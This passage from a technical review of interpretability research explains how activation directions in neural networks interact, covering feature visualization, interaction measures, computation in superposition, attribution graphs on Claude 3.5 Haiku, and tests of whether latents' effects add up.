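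Accepting this reply means abandoning the claim that a list of features is enough, since much of the explanation now depends on the connections. The reply also works best for computations as tidy as line breaking. Gurnee and colleagues write that dictionaries impose a "complexity tax" by breaking the model into many small pieces. They could replace the pieces with a simpler curve because they already knew which quantity to look for, and they expect this to be much harder for concepts with no obvious numerical scale. The reply also doesn't cover a search like AlphaZero's, which runs the network many times and combines the results outside it, so the reasons for a move may never appear together in one activation vector.

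## What does interpolating between two directions show, and what does it miss?

A pair is the simplest combination of directions to study. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues combined neurons two at a time and made pictures of the results.

### Adding and interpolating neurons

"Feature Visualization" (Olah et al., 2017) describes optimising an image to activate two neurons at once. Adding a neuron for black-and-white images to one for mosaics produced a black-and-white mosaic. The paper compares this to arithmetic with word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen".

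Interpolation varies the balance between the two neurons. If a and b are their outputs, each image maximises

(1 − t)a + tb

for a different value of t. At t = 0 only the first neuron counts, at t = 1 only the second, and in between both do. Laid side by side, the images show one neuron's preferred picture turning into the other's.

The images are hard to compare if we make them separately. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) explains that two runs with the same objective will put eyes and other landmarks in different places. These differences in layout can hide the differences due to t. To fix this, we can build each image from a coarse part that all the images share and a detailed part of its own. This makes the images more likely to have the same layout, without changing the objective.

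Olah and colleagues also added an alignment term to the objective, which favors images that produce similar activations in earlier layers. A smooth transition between two neurons is therefore partly a product of the method, and isn't good evidence that the network represents them as two ends of a scale.

The pictures show whether one image can activate both neurons, and how. In the black-and-white mosaic, for example, the two properties merged, though the result could have been a coloured mosaic next to a grey photograph. Unlike searching through photographs, optimisation also lets us take an existing example and find out what would have to change in it for another neuron to activate.

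However, all of this concerns only the part of the network between the image and the chosen layer, because the objective adds a and b together without involving the later layers. An interaction between two directions is the part of their joint effect on the output that their separate effects don't account for. So two neurons could blend well in a picture and still have purely additive effects on the output.

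### Other limits of the pictures

Interpolation covers only a line of mixtures, while two directions can take any combination of strengths. Weak activations never appear, because stronger ones always score higher on the objective. Some balanced mixtures don't appear either. Suppose only three images are possible, and they give the two neurons outputs of 10 and 0, 4 and 4, and 0 and 10. The second image scores 4 whatever the value of t, and one of the others always scores at least 5. An optimiser that finds the best image will therefore switch from the first to the third and never produce the second.

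The optimised image also activates neurons outside the pair. In a layer with 512 neurons, the objective leaves the other 510 unconstrained. A mosaic is bound to activate some neurons for edges and colours, and their activity will change along with t. If something in a later layer responds to the image at t = 0.5, we can't tell whether the pair caused the response.

The images may also be unlike anything the network normally receives. *Feature Visualization* reports that unconstrained optimisation gives noisy images full of fine patterns, which activate neurons in ways that "don't occur in real life". Researchers can suppress these patterns by penalising fine detail, or by requiring the image to keep activating the neurons when they shift or rotate it slightly. They can also use a second model, trained on real photographs, to keep the images realistic, but then it may be unclear whether part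 of an image comes from the network or the second model. Even a realistic image may activate two neurons that are never active together in real photographs.

We could avoid the last two problems by starting from a real photograph and steering along two directions in its activations. But the result might hold only for that photograph, because the directions' combined effect can depend on what else is active.

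### Three directions that only work together

Suppose a neuron in a later layer detects fireboats. Its inputs a, b and c are the readings along directions for windows, cranes and water, each between 0 and 1, and its output is

f = ReLU(a + b + c − 2)

| Fully active directions | a + b + c − 2 | f |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 0 |
| Any one | −1 | 0 |
| Any two | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

All three directions together give an output of 1, but if we test them in pairs, with the third at 0, the output is 0 at every strength. From the pairs alone, we would wrongly conclude that none of the directions matters to this neuron.

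With water in the photograph (c = 1), windows and a crane together now raise the output to 1, while either alone leaves it at 0. An interpolation could still miss this interaction. If we steer in a straight line from windows alone (a = 1, b = 0) to a crane alone (a = 0, b = 1), a + b stays at 1 throughout, so the output stays at 0.

To measure such effects, we compare the outputs for different subsets of the directions. Write f(ab) for the output when a and b are 1 and c is 0, and f(∅) for the output when all three are 0. The second-order interaction is the joint effect of two directions minus their separate effects, which works out as

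I(ab) = f(ab) − f(a) − f(b) + f(∅) = 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0

The other two pairs also give 0. The third-order interaction is what remains of the joint effect of all three after we subtract the separate effects and the second-order interactions:

I(abc) = f(abc) − f(ab) − f(ac) − f(bc) + f(a) + f(b) + f(c) − f(∅) = 1

The three-way interaction equals the change in a pair's interaction when we add the third direction. With water, the interaction between windows and cranes is f(abc) − f(ac) − f(bc) + f(c) = 1, compared with 0 without water.

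The same pattern extends to interactions among any number of directions. We take the output for every subset of the chosen directions, add the outputs where an even number of directions is missing, and subtract the rest. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) uses this measure under its name from game theory, the Harsanyi dividend. The sum of f(∅), the separate effects and all the interactions among the active directions equals the output exactly.

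In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) use the same differences but allow any set of other directions to be active in the background. They also prove that directions don't interact if the rest of the network computes a linear function plus a constant over the activations tested. Any interaction must therefore come from a nonlinear step between the layer and the output.

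Because a pair's interaction depends on the background, researchers often average it over many backgrounds. For windows and cranes, the average over photographs with and without water is 0.5, which is wrong for both kinds of photograph. If the interaction were 1 with water and −1 without it, the average would be 0 even though the pair interacted in every photograph.

In *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied interactions between pairs of input parts, such as image patches, rather than directions inside the network. They averaged each pair's interaction separately for each background size, meaning the number of other parts present. They call this number the "order" of the interaction, which is not the number of interacting parts. Across several kinds of network, pairs interacted strongly when few or nearly all of the other parts were present,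 and weakly in between.

They attribute the dip to the much larger number of medium-sized backgrounds, which makes the training signal for the interaction inconsistent. With 12 parts, for example, a pair has one background containing none of the other ten parts but 252 containing five. Averaging could also produce some of the dip, since positive and negative interactions have more chance to cancel over 252 backgrounds than over one. Either way, a pair's effect against an almost empty background is a poor guide to its effect in an ordinary photograph.

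### Counting the combinations

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet have just under 300 active latents per token, which suggests that real layers may have hundreds of active directions. Three hundred active directions form 44,850 pairs, 4,455,100 triples and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ subsets.

At a thousand tests per second, testing all the pairs would take 45 seconds, all the triples about 74 minutes, and all the sets of five more than seven months. Testing every subset would take about 2 × 10⁸⁷ seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. These times are for a single token, and the next token would have a different set of active directions.

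If every subset of the 300 directions could have a large interaction unrelated to the others, we would have to test all 2 × 10⁹⁰ subsets. But if no interaction involves more than two directions, 45,151 numbers determine the output for every subset (one for the baseline, 300 for the separate effects and 44,850 for the pairs). If only a few hundred of those numbers are far from zero, we need even fewer tests. We can measure the output for random subsets and look for a model with few terms that fits the results. We need experiments to find out whether trained networks are this simple.

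The evidence from parts of the input is encouraging. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) hid random sets of words, sentences or image patches from language and image-text models and recorded how the output changed. They fitted decision trees to the results and extracted the interactions from them. About 200 terms matched the accuracy of the full set, both for film reviews of 256 to 512 words and for captioned images. For a 300-word input, they would allow at most about 20,000 model runs.

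They also found that large interactions usually contain smaller ones. When they removed one part from one of the strongest interactions, the remaining set was also among the strongest more than 80 percent of the time. So a search can start with small sets and add parts to them.

Butler and colleagues' method would detect an interaction in the fireboat neuron, which seems to be a counterexample because its pairs have no interaction when tested alone. They hide parts at random, so their smaller terms average over many backgrounds. Half of those backgrounds would include water, so the interaction between windows and cranes would average 0.5, which is easy to detect. A neuron that needed ten inputs at once would be much harder to find this way. A given pair would interact only when the other eight inputs were all present, so its average interaction would be 1/256.

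*Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) tested every subset of an input's parts, which limited it to about ten parts per input. It allowed two kinds of interaction, one that takes effect when all the parts in a set are present and one that takes effect when at least one is, so ten parts have 2,048 possible interactions. The average number with a noticeable effect ranged from about 10 to 79, depending on the model. The 100 strongest reproduced the outputs for all subsets with an R² of 0.997.

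The fitting method searches for a description with few interactions, so some of this sparsity comes from the method itself. But 100 terms could not have fitted random outputs nearly as well. A more serious limit is that results from ten hand-picked phrases or patches may not hold for 300 directions.

Neither study shows that directions inside a network behave the same way, although Butler and colleagues did find interactions within and between layers in a case study of attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B. Ma and colleagues have measured interactions among 16 dictionary latents at a time.

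### Combinations from real photographs

Researchers can look only at the combinations of directions that occur in real data, rather than testing every combination. *Feature Visualization* led to two attempts to do this, both on GoogLeNet.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* starts from a single photograph. A layer of GoogLeNet has hundreds of neurons at each position in the image, which gives tens of thousands of values, too many for a person to examine. The article reduces these to a few non-negative groups of neurons, and shows each group with a picture of what it responds to and a map of where it is active in the photograph. This avoids two problems with interpolation, because the groups come from a real input and include all of the layer's neurons.

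The groups are a summary, though, and according to the article, any summary loses information. Each photograph also has its own groups, so we can't follow one group across many images to see whether its effect changes with the background.

The article estimates how much a neuron or group contributes to the network's answer by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the answer's score rises with it. This works for additive effects but can fail badly when directions interact. When all three of the fireboat neuron's inputs are 1, the output rises at a rate of 1 with each of them. Each input is therefore assigned a contribution of 1, for a total of 3, although the output is only 1. If we instead switch the inputs on one at a time, the last one gets all the credit. The article acknowledges that credit can depend on the path in this way. It says this is not a dominant problem for high-level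 features, but bases this on experience and gives no measurements.

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) wanted an overview of the whole layer. They ran a million photographs through GoogLeNet and kept the activation vector from one random position in each. They then used UMAP to arrange the vectors on a flat map, with similar ones close together. They divided the map into a grid, averaged the vectors in each cell, and made a picture for each average. They labelled each cell with the class it most supported, such as "seashore" or "lemon".

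The atlas covers combinations that nobody would have thought to test. In a version comparing grey whales with great white sharks, one cell on the shark side looked like a baseball. The network seemed to use the same detector for red stitching and for a shark's teeth and pink mouth. When Carter and colleagues pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's classification changed to "great white shark". They tried ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each, and about two in five classifications changed to the intended class. The atlas can therefore help predict the network's behaviour, though adversarial patches, which researchers optimise to fool a network, succeed far more often.

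Averaging the vectors in a cell can produce a picture that combines two features that never occurred together. For example, if half the vectors are (2, 0) and half are (0, 2), their average is (1, 1), so the picture will show both features. Vectors in the same cell are usually similar, which limits the problem, but Carter and colleagues warn that a badly chosen cell size can hide important features. The layout also depends on the settings of the program that makes the map.

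They also write that atlases "completely lose the original compositional structure". They estimate that a couple of hundred neurons can mix to form any activation vector. A cell shows only the resulting mixture, so the atlas does not help predict a combination that was not in the sample.

The cells' labels are averages too. In the atlas, the cells for windows, a crane and water all support "fireboat", but the cell for windows supports "streetcar" even more strongly. Its label averages over photographs taken on water and photographs taken in the street, so we can't tell from it whether water changes what the windows contribute.

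## How do directions affect one another inside a network?

Whether water changes what windows contribute to "fireboat" depends on the steps between the layer and the output. Suppose first that all these steps are linear, so that the output is w · h + c, where w is a fixed list of weights and c is a constant. Adding α times a direction d₁ to the activation h changes the output by α(w · d₁), and adding β times d₂ changes it by β(w · d₂). If we add both, the output is

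w · (h + αd₁ + βd₂) + c = (w · h + c) + α(w · d₁) + β(w · d₂)

Adding several directions to the input of a linear layer changes its output by exactly the sum of the changes each direction would cause alone. This holds for any starting activation and any number of directions, even if the directions overlap. It also holds for several linear layers in a row, because together they still compute a linear function. Every interaction must therefore come from a nonlinear step, as Ma and colleagues proved.

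Ablating overlapping directions can make them seem to interact when they don't. Let h be (2, 1), let d₁ be (1, 0) and d₂ be (0.6, 0.8), and let the output be the first coordinate. Ablating d₁ leaves (0, 1) and lowers the output by 2. Ablating d₂ leaves (0.8, −0.6) and lowers it by 1.2. Ablating both leaves (0, 0), which lowers the output by 2 instead of 3.2. The network is linear, but each ablation removes some of what the other would have removed. If we instead write h as 1.25d₁ + 1.25d₂ and subtract each term separately, the output falls by 1.25 and 0.75, which add up to the 2 lost when both are removed.

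A transformer has nonlinear steps of three kinds: the activation functions in its MLPs, the normalisation that rescales its activations, and attention.

### Thresholds on sums

A neuron adds the contributions of all the active directions and then applies its activation function to the total. When the photograph contains water, the fireboat neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1), which is a logical AND if a and b are each 0 or 1. A neuron that computes ReLU(1 − a − b) instead outputs 1 only when neither feature is present. Either feature alone lowers the output to 0, and adding the other has no further effect, so the joint effect is −1 although the separate effects add up to −2.

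With a ReLU, two directions interact through a neuron only if the neuron's input is above zero for some combinations of their values and below zero for others. Otherwise, the neuron either is linear across all combinations or outputs zero for all of them. Other active features can move the input towards zero or away from it, as water did for the fireboat neuron. Many language models use smoother activation functions, which curve slightly even away from zero, so small interactions can remain there.

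A threshold on a sum can't detect every kind of combination. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a "parallelogram constraint", which we can derive for a unit meant to detect pairs of numbers that add up to 5. Let p(x) be the first number's contribution to the unit's input and q(y) the second's, with the bias included in q. If the unit is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, then p(1) + q(4) and p(2) + q(3) are both positive. Their total is also positive, and we can regroup it as

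[p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

At least one of these brackets must be positive, so the unit is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. A network therefore needs an intermediate step between receiving two numbers and detecting their sum.

Ameisen and colleagues found such steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the latents of a cross-layer transcoder. For 36 + 59, some latents respond to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, while others respond to the approximate size of the two numbers. Later latents combine "ends in 5" with "about 92" to give 95. When the researchers suppressed the latents for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had taken the last digit from 9 + 9 and left the tens digit unchanged. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91, so this account is incomplete.

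### Normalisation

Transformers rescale the residual stream before each attention layer and MLP. The usual methods divide the activation vector by its length, up to a constant factor, and some first subtract the mean of its entries. Since the length depends on all the active features, each feature affects the values the next layer receives along the others' directions, even if those directions are perpendicular.

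Suppose we add a component that is perpendicular to the activation vector and just as long. The vector becomes √2 times as long, so after normalisation, every reading along a direction perpendicular to the new component falls by 29.3 percent. A second component of the same length, perpendicular to both, would have the same effect on its own. Adding both makes the vector √3 times as long and cuts readings along directions perpendicular to both components by 42.3 percent. The two components interact, because this is less than the 58.6 percent we get by summing their separate effects.

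Through normalisation, a component a tenth as long as the activation vector reduces the other readings by only 0.5 percent. The effect is therefore small when one of hundreds of features changes slightly, but steering with a large vector can weaken everything else in the activation.

### Products in attention

An attention head moves information from one token to another. It first computes a score for each pair of tokens, which is the dot product of a "query" from the token that receives information and a "key" from the token that might supply it. The query and the key are both linear functions of the normalised activations. If the receiving token's activation is a sum of features with values fᵢ, and the supplying token's is a sum of features with values gⱼ, then the score is

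Σ fᵢgⱼMᵢⱼ

where the sum runs over all pairs of features, one from each token. The number Mᵢⱼ depends only on the two features' directions and the head's weights.

Attention thus multiplies a feature at one token by a feature at another. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's line-breaking heads, for instance, the query and key come from the character count and the line width. If two features have the values 2 and 3 and Mᵢⱼ is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. Removing either feature, or both, removes all 3. With 300 active features at each token, a single score is a sum of 90,000 such products.

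The head then converts its scores into weights that add up to 1, so raising one token's weight lowers the others. If two tokens both have a score of 0, each gets a weight of 0.5. Raising the first token's score by 2 gives it a weight of 0.88, and raising the second token's score by 2 as well returns both weights to 0.5. The head then multiplies each weight by the information it copies from that token. How much of a feature arrives can therefore depend on at least three features: one in the query, one in the key, and the one being copied.

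### Neurons that serve several features

Some interactions are useful to the network, such as the AND of two features, while others arise only because features share neurons. Both kinds of nonlinear effect matter in a toy model that Elhage and colleagues trained to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. Each feature was usually 0 and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. With a separate circuit for each feature, 40 neurons could handle only 20 features, because each circuit needs two neurons to compute |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

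When each feature was present at least 30 percent of the time, every neuron served a single feature. At 3 percent, a few neurons each served many of the less important features, and at 0.1 percent every neuron served more than one feature. The network had learned both to store features in superposition and to compute with them.

Elhage and colleagues traced how some of these neurons limit interference. One neuron takes in two features with weights of, say, 2 and −½, and passes its result to their outputs with weights of ½ and 2. If only the first feature is present, with the value 1, the neuron outputs 2. It adds 1 to the first output, which is correct, and 4 to the second, which should be 0. If only the second feature is present, with the value −1, the neuron outputs ½. It adds the correct 1 to the second output and only ¼ to the first. The first feature therefore interferes with the second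 much more than the second interferes with the first.

Another neuron corrects the large error by lowering the second output whenever the first feature is positive. If it subtracts 5, the second output becomes 4 − 5 = −1, which the final ReLU turns into 0. But when both features are present, the shared neuron outputs 2.5, and the second output is 5 − 5 = 0 instead of 1. The two features interact, although they are separate in the task. This error has little effect on average because the features rarely occur together.

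### Reading every pair from shared neurons

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues asked how many neurons a layer needs to compute the AND of every pair of features. With one neuron for each pair, 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons. Their construction needs far fewer if only a few features are active at once.

Each neuron takes its input from a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. It outputs the number of active features in its subset minus one, or 0 if none are active. To read the AND of two features, we average the outputs of the neurons whose subsets contain both. To see why this works, suppose there are 1,000 neurons, each subset contains any given feature with probability 0.1, and features A, B and C are active while D and E are not.

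| Pair | Correct answer | Average output of the neurons that share the pair |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1.1 |
| A and D | 0 | 0.2 |
| D and E | 0 | 0.03 |

About ten neurons contain both A and B, and each outputs 1, or 2 if it also contains C. The neurons that contain A and D output 0 unless they also contain B or C, which few of them do. The table gives expected values. With only about ten neurons for each pair, chance variation would still cause many wrong answers. Wider layers reduce these errors.

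If the input features are in superposition, one of the paper's theorems shows that the network's width needs to grow only as the square root of the number of features, apart from logarithmic factors. The abstract gives a weaker result, with an exponent of 2/3 instead of 1/2. The 2/3 exponent also appears in the paper's construction for many layers in sequence, where every second layer cleans up the errors of the one before.

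These results describe how the required width grows, so they give little idea of how wide a real layer would need to be. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features, the logarithmic factor alone is about 25 billion in the version without superposed inputs. The results also assume that each feature is either present or absent, and that only a fixed number can be active.

The error-correcting layers may also cause directions to interact. A network that corrects small errors should hardly react to a small push in any direction, but two such pushes could have a large effect together. Hänni and colleagues cite weak evidence for such correction in GPT-2, whose output barely changes when an activation is moved slightly.

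### Readable without training

Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights makes the AND of every pair of features readable. To read the AND of two features, we add the outputs of the neurons whose weights for those features have the same sign, and subtract the outputs of the neurons whose weights for them have opposite signs.

Suppose the weights follow a standard normal distribution, there is no bias, and no other features are active. If only one of the two features is present, both groups of neurons output 0.40 on average, so their difference is zero. If both are present, neurons whose two weights have the same sign output 0.80 on average, while those with opposite signs output 0.33 because their weights partly cancel before the ReLU. The difference between the groups' averages therefore indicates whether both features are present.

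A successful probe for "dog and grass" could therefore detect a combination that no later layer uses. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this explains why Marks found that probes on language models could read arbitrary "exactly one of these two" combinations. They also urge caution about sparse autoencoder latents, which may represent features the model doesn't use. But Shi and colleagues point out that the proof constructs the readout from the layer's weights and doesn't guarantee that a probe could learn it from a limited number of examples.

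### Computing takes more width than storing

The width needed to store features grows only with the logarithm of their number, as long as few are active at once. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that computing new features is much more expensive. For m new features, such as the ANDs of m chosen pairs, the required width is at least on the order of

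√(m log m)

The simplest version of the proof is a counting argument. Suppose a single architecture must be able to compute m ANDs in any order, with its weights determining the order. There are m! possible orders, so the weights must contain at least log₂(m!) bits, which is roughly m log m. A square matrix for n neurons has n² weights. If the number of bits per weight and the number of layers are fixed, n² must be at least on the order of m log m.

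For m = 1,000,000 ANDs, log₂(m!) is about 18.5 million bits. One square matrix with 16 bits per weight can hold that much if the layer has at least 1,075 neurons. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of ANDs this limit allows, but squares the number of nearly perpendicular directions that the standard proof guarantees. Adler and Shavit came close to the limit by constructing networks that compute such ANDs exactly with a width on the order of √m log m, if the number of active inputs stays fixed.

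The limit holds even if the network is allowed to get a fixed share of test inputs wrong, as long as that share is below half. But it applies to an architecture that must handle a whole family of tasks, and Shi and colleagues stress that it doesn't constrain a network built for one of them. This is why the construction by Hänni and colleagues can compute all 499,500 pairwise ANDs of 1,000 features with a width that seems to break the limit. It always computes the same list, so its weights don't have to specify which pairs to compute or in what order.

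### Does training find these solutions?

In the absolute-value model, training did find a solution with shared neurons. According to Adler and Shavit, later work found one of their techniques in small networks trained by gradient descent. The technique routes inputs to overlapping groups of neurons, with each group serving a particular output.

Toy models can also mislead. *Compressed Computation* (2025) objects that much earlier work involves largely trivial computation. It adds that when a hidden layer is narrower than the input, it is hard to tell computation in superposition from computation merely compressed into fewer neurons. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute that shows how easy it is to misread a toy model. In 2025 Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. It did better than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and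 ignores the rest, so they concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

In 2026 Bhagat and colleagues showed that the setup had slightly mixed the features in the target outputs. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a network on the unmixed task and found that it handled half the features and dropped the others.

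The result changed when the researchers replaced the squared error with the fourth power of the error, which penalises a few large errors more than many small ones. Each feature now used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When they moved one feature's pattern of activity to another feature's neurons, the strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. The outputs averaged about 81 percent of their correct size. Training can therefore find shared circuits for this task, but whether it does depends on how errors are penalised.

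### Attribution graphs

In a trained language model, researchers have to find the connections between features as well as the features themselves. Ameisen and colleagues developed attribution graphs to trace how latents affect one another on a single prompt. To build these graphs, they replace the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, in which one latent can write to several layers.

They then run the original model on the prompt and record how much each attention head attends to each token and the number each normalisation step divides by. They freeze both at these values in the graph. At each layer and token, they also add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP's output and the transcoder's. With these changes, the replacement produces exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt.

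Freezing makes every path between two latents linear. A latent's input is then the sum of contributions from earlier latents, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. Each contribution is the source's activation multiplied by a weight that is fixed for the prompt, and the graph shows it as an arrow. Complete graphs can have millions of arrows, so the researchers keep only the parts that most influence the output. The pruned graph typically has a tenth of the latents and other nodes, and explains about 20 percent less of the behaviour.

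The only interactions left in the graph are those at the latents' own thresholds. Suppose a latent is active only if its input exceeds 1, and it receives 0.7 from a "Texas" latent and 0.6 from a "capital" latent. Its activation is 1.3, which the arrows divide into 0.7 and 0.6. But removing either source would reduce the activation to zero, because neither contribution exceeds 1 alone. The arrows show only what each source contributed on this prompt, so we need to know the threshold or run an experiment to find out what a different combination would do.

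### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million latents. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". Arora and colleagues later traced a similar question through Llama's neurons.

The researchers grouped latents with related meanings by hand. In the resulting graph, "Dallas" latents activate "Texas" latents, and "capital" latents activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes naming a capital. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups both activate a "say Austin" group. The graph also has a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

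The researchers tested the graph by pushing each group's activations below zero in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave answers that weren't capitals. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

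The swap is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step for the state. The effects of suppression on other latents are weaker evidence, because the method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer. Lindsey and colleagues point out that this makes some agreement with the graph's direct connections automatic, and they give more weight to changes in the model's answer.

### How much of the model the graphs explain

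Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and they say that even in these cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Ameisen and colleagues made their main measurements on a smaller model with 18 layers. Their largest transcoder, with 10 million latents, had a replacement score of 0.61, which means they could trace 61 percent of the influence on the output back to the prompt's tokens. The other 39 percent started from error terms that nobody can interpret. Transcoders trained on each layer separately scored only 0.37. Without error terms or freezing, the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 percent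 confidence, so easy predictions didn't inflate the result.

A graph can account for the output and still describe the wrong mechanism. To test for this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to activations in the frozen replacement and the original model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a normalised dot product of about 0.8. The differences grew with each layer, most of all in the sizes of the changes. The researchers suspect frozen normalisation is the cause, because the replacement no longer shrinks the other readings when a vector grows. Across pairs of latents, however, the influence in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the earlier latent, so the graphs are useful for choosing which experiments to run.

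Cross-layer transcoders can also hide interactions. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another over several layers. The cross-layer version merged the repeated Copenhagen latents into latents at the first layer. This made the graph easier to read but hid the feedback.

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs. It's less clear that circuits have to be built from transcoder latents. In the 2025 tests, transcoders clearly outperformed MLP neurons whose weak activations had been set to zero. But in 2026, Arora and colleagues found neuron circuits about as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder latents.

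### The missing attention patterns

An attribution graph shows what information attention moves, but not why. In one example, the 18-layer model had to complete the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" after the letter N. The graph showed how "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" led to "DAG", but showed almost no influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues think "National" mattered mainly by changing where the model attended. Neither the graph nor their tests of it could reveal such an effect, because both held attention patterns fixed.

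We could fill this gap using the sum of products for attention scores. If we write both tokens' activations as sums of latents, we can calculate how much each pair of latents adds to the score and look for the pairs that direct attention to a token. Each pair's contribution depends on both latents together, so an ordinary arrow from one latent to another can't represent it. The result also depends on how well the latents reconstruct the activations, because each token's reconstruction error is multiplied by the other token's latents and error.

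### Connections that are never used

An attribution graph covers one prompt. To describe a model more generally, researchers want a list of connections that hold for every prompt. The direct connections between transcoder latents seem to provide such a list, since they are the same for every input.

However, almost all latents connect to one another in this way. Millions of latents share the same residual stream, so their directions and encoder weights overlap by accident. Ameisen and colleagues examined a latent that promotes the names of games and found that many of its strongest connections were to apparently unrelated latents. Such interference weights can be large but have no effect on ordinary text if the latents they connect are never active together.

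To filter them out, the researchers multiply each connection by a measure of how active the first latent tends to be when the second is active:

V × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

Here V is the original connection, aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of the first and second latents, and E is the average over many texts. If V is 2 but the latents are never active together, the result is 0. If V is 0.1 but the first latent averages 5 when the second is active, the result is 0.5. After this correction, many more of the game latent's strongest connections made sense.

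The correction can make a tiny connection look important just because two latents often occur together. Ameisen and colleagues also report that it handles inhibition badly. If one latent always switches another off, the two are never active together, so their connection gets a value of 0 even though it matters a great deal. Restricting attention to a narrow task worked better for addition, where most connections among the relevant latents were interpretable without any correction.

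A connection that has no effect on ordinary text can still matter when someone steers along several directions at once or designs an input that activates an unusual combination of them. Elhage and colleagues tested a related weakness in their toy models by making small changes to many features whose directions overlapped with a target feature's direction. The changes were at most a tenth as long as an average input. As superposition formed, the models became more than three times as vulnerable to these changes, even though each overlap was small.

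## Can the joint effect of many directions be predicted from their separate effects?

Directions can interact, and how much they usually do determines whether researchers can test them one at a time and add up the results. If interactions are large, a list of separate effects could be badly misleading. Ma and colleagues measured how well the sum of separate effects predicts the joint effect of 16 dictionary latents at a time.

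### Removing latents in combination

The experiment starts with a prompt, such as a sentence that stops just before its verb. Ma and colleagues recorded the activation vector at one layer and one token position, and picked the 16 latents with the highest activations. To remove a latent, they subtracted its activation times its direction from the vector. They left the rest of the vector unchanged, including the part the dictionary does not reconstruct, so keeping all 16 latents gives the original vector.

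The 16 latents have 65,536 subsets. Ma and colleagues drew 384 of them at random, keeping each latent with a probability of one half. For each subset drawn, they ran the rest of the model and recorded one number, such as the score of the correct verb minus the score of the wrong one. They used 256 subsets to fit each formula and the other 128 to test it. The first-order formula has 17 coefficients: a constant and one effect for each latent. The pairwise formula adds a coefficient for each of the 120 pairs.

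Their measure, the additivity residual, is the share of the variation that the best first-order formula leaves unexplained:

residual = average squared error of the best sum / variance of the output across subsets

This measure is 0 if the latents are exactly additive and 1 if no sum of their separate effects explains any of the variation. Suppose there are only two latents, a and b, and the output is 0 with neither, 1 with either one alone and 3 with both. The interaction is then 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1.

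| Latents kept | Output | Best sum | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| a | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| b | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Both | 3 | 2.75 | 0.25 |

The best sum gives each latent an effect of 1.5, halfway between its effect without the other latent (1) and with it (2). Dividing the average squared error, 0.0625, by the variance of the outputs, 1.1875, gives a residual of 0.053. With two latents, the average squared error is always the square of the interaction divided by 16.

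In this example, the sum explains 95 percent of the variation even though a third of the joint effect comes from the interaction. The unexplained variation can therefore be small when the interaction is fairly large. Even if the output is 1 with both latents and 0 otherwise, the best sum leaves only a third of the variation unexplained. For the fireboat neuron, whose three inputs have an effect only together, the best sum leaves 57 percent unexplained, and adding terms for pairs of inputs reduces that to 14 percent.

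The effects in the best sum also differ from those we would find by testing each latent separately. Adding either latent alone raises the output by 1, so we would predict a rise of 2 for both. Removing either one from the full set lowers the output by 2, so we would predict a drop of 4 for removing both, but the real drop is 3. Ma and colleagues estimated the fitted effects from combinations, so those effects average over both situations. A low residual shows that a good sum exists, but a researcher who tested the latents one at a time might not find it.

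### How well sums work for removal

Ma and colleagues tested 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, and the median residual was above zero in all of them. The fitting procedure can't explain this, because the residual fell to rounding error when they replaced the model's output with a linear function of the activation.

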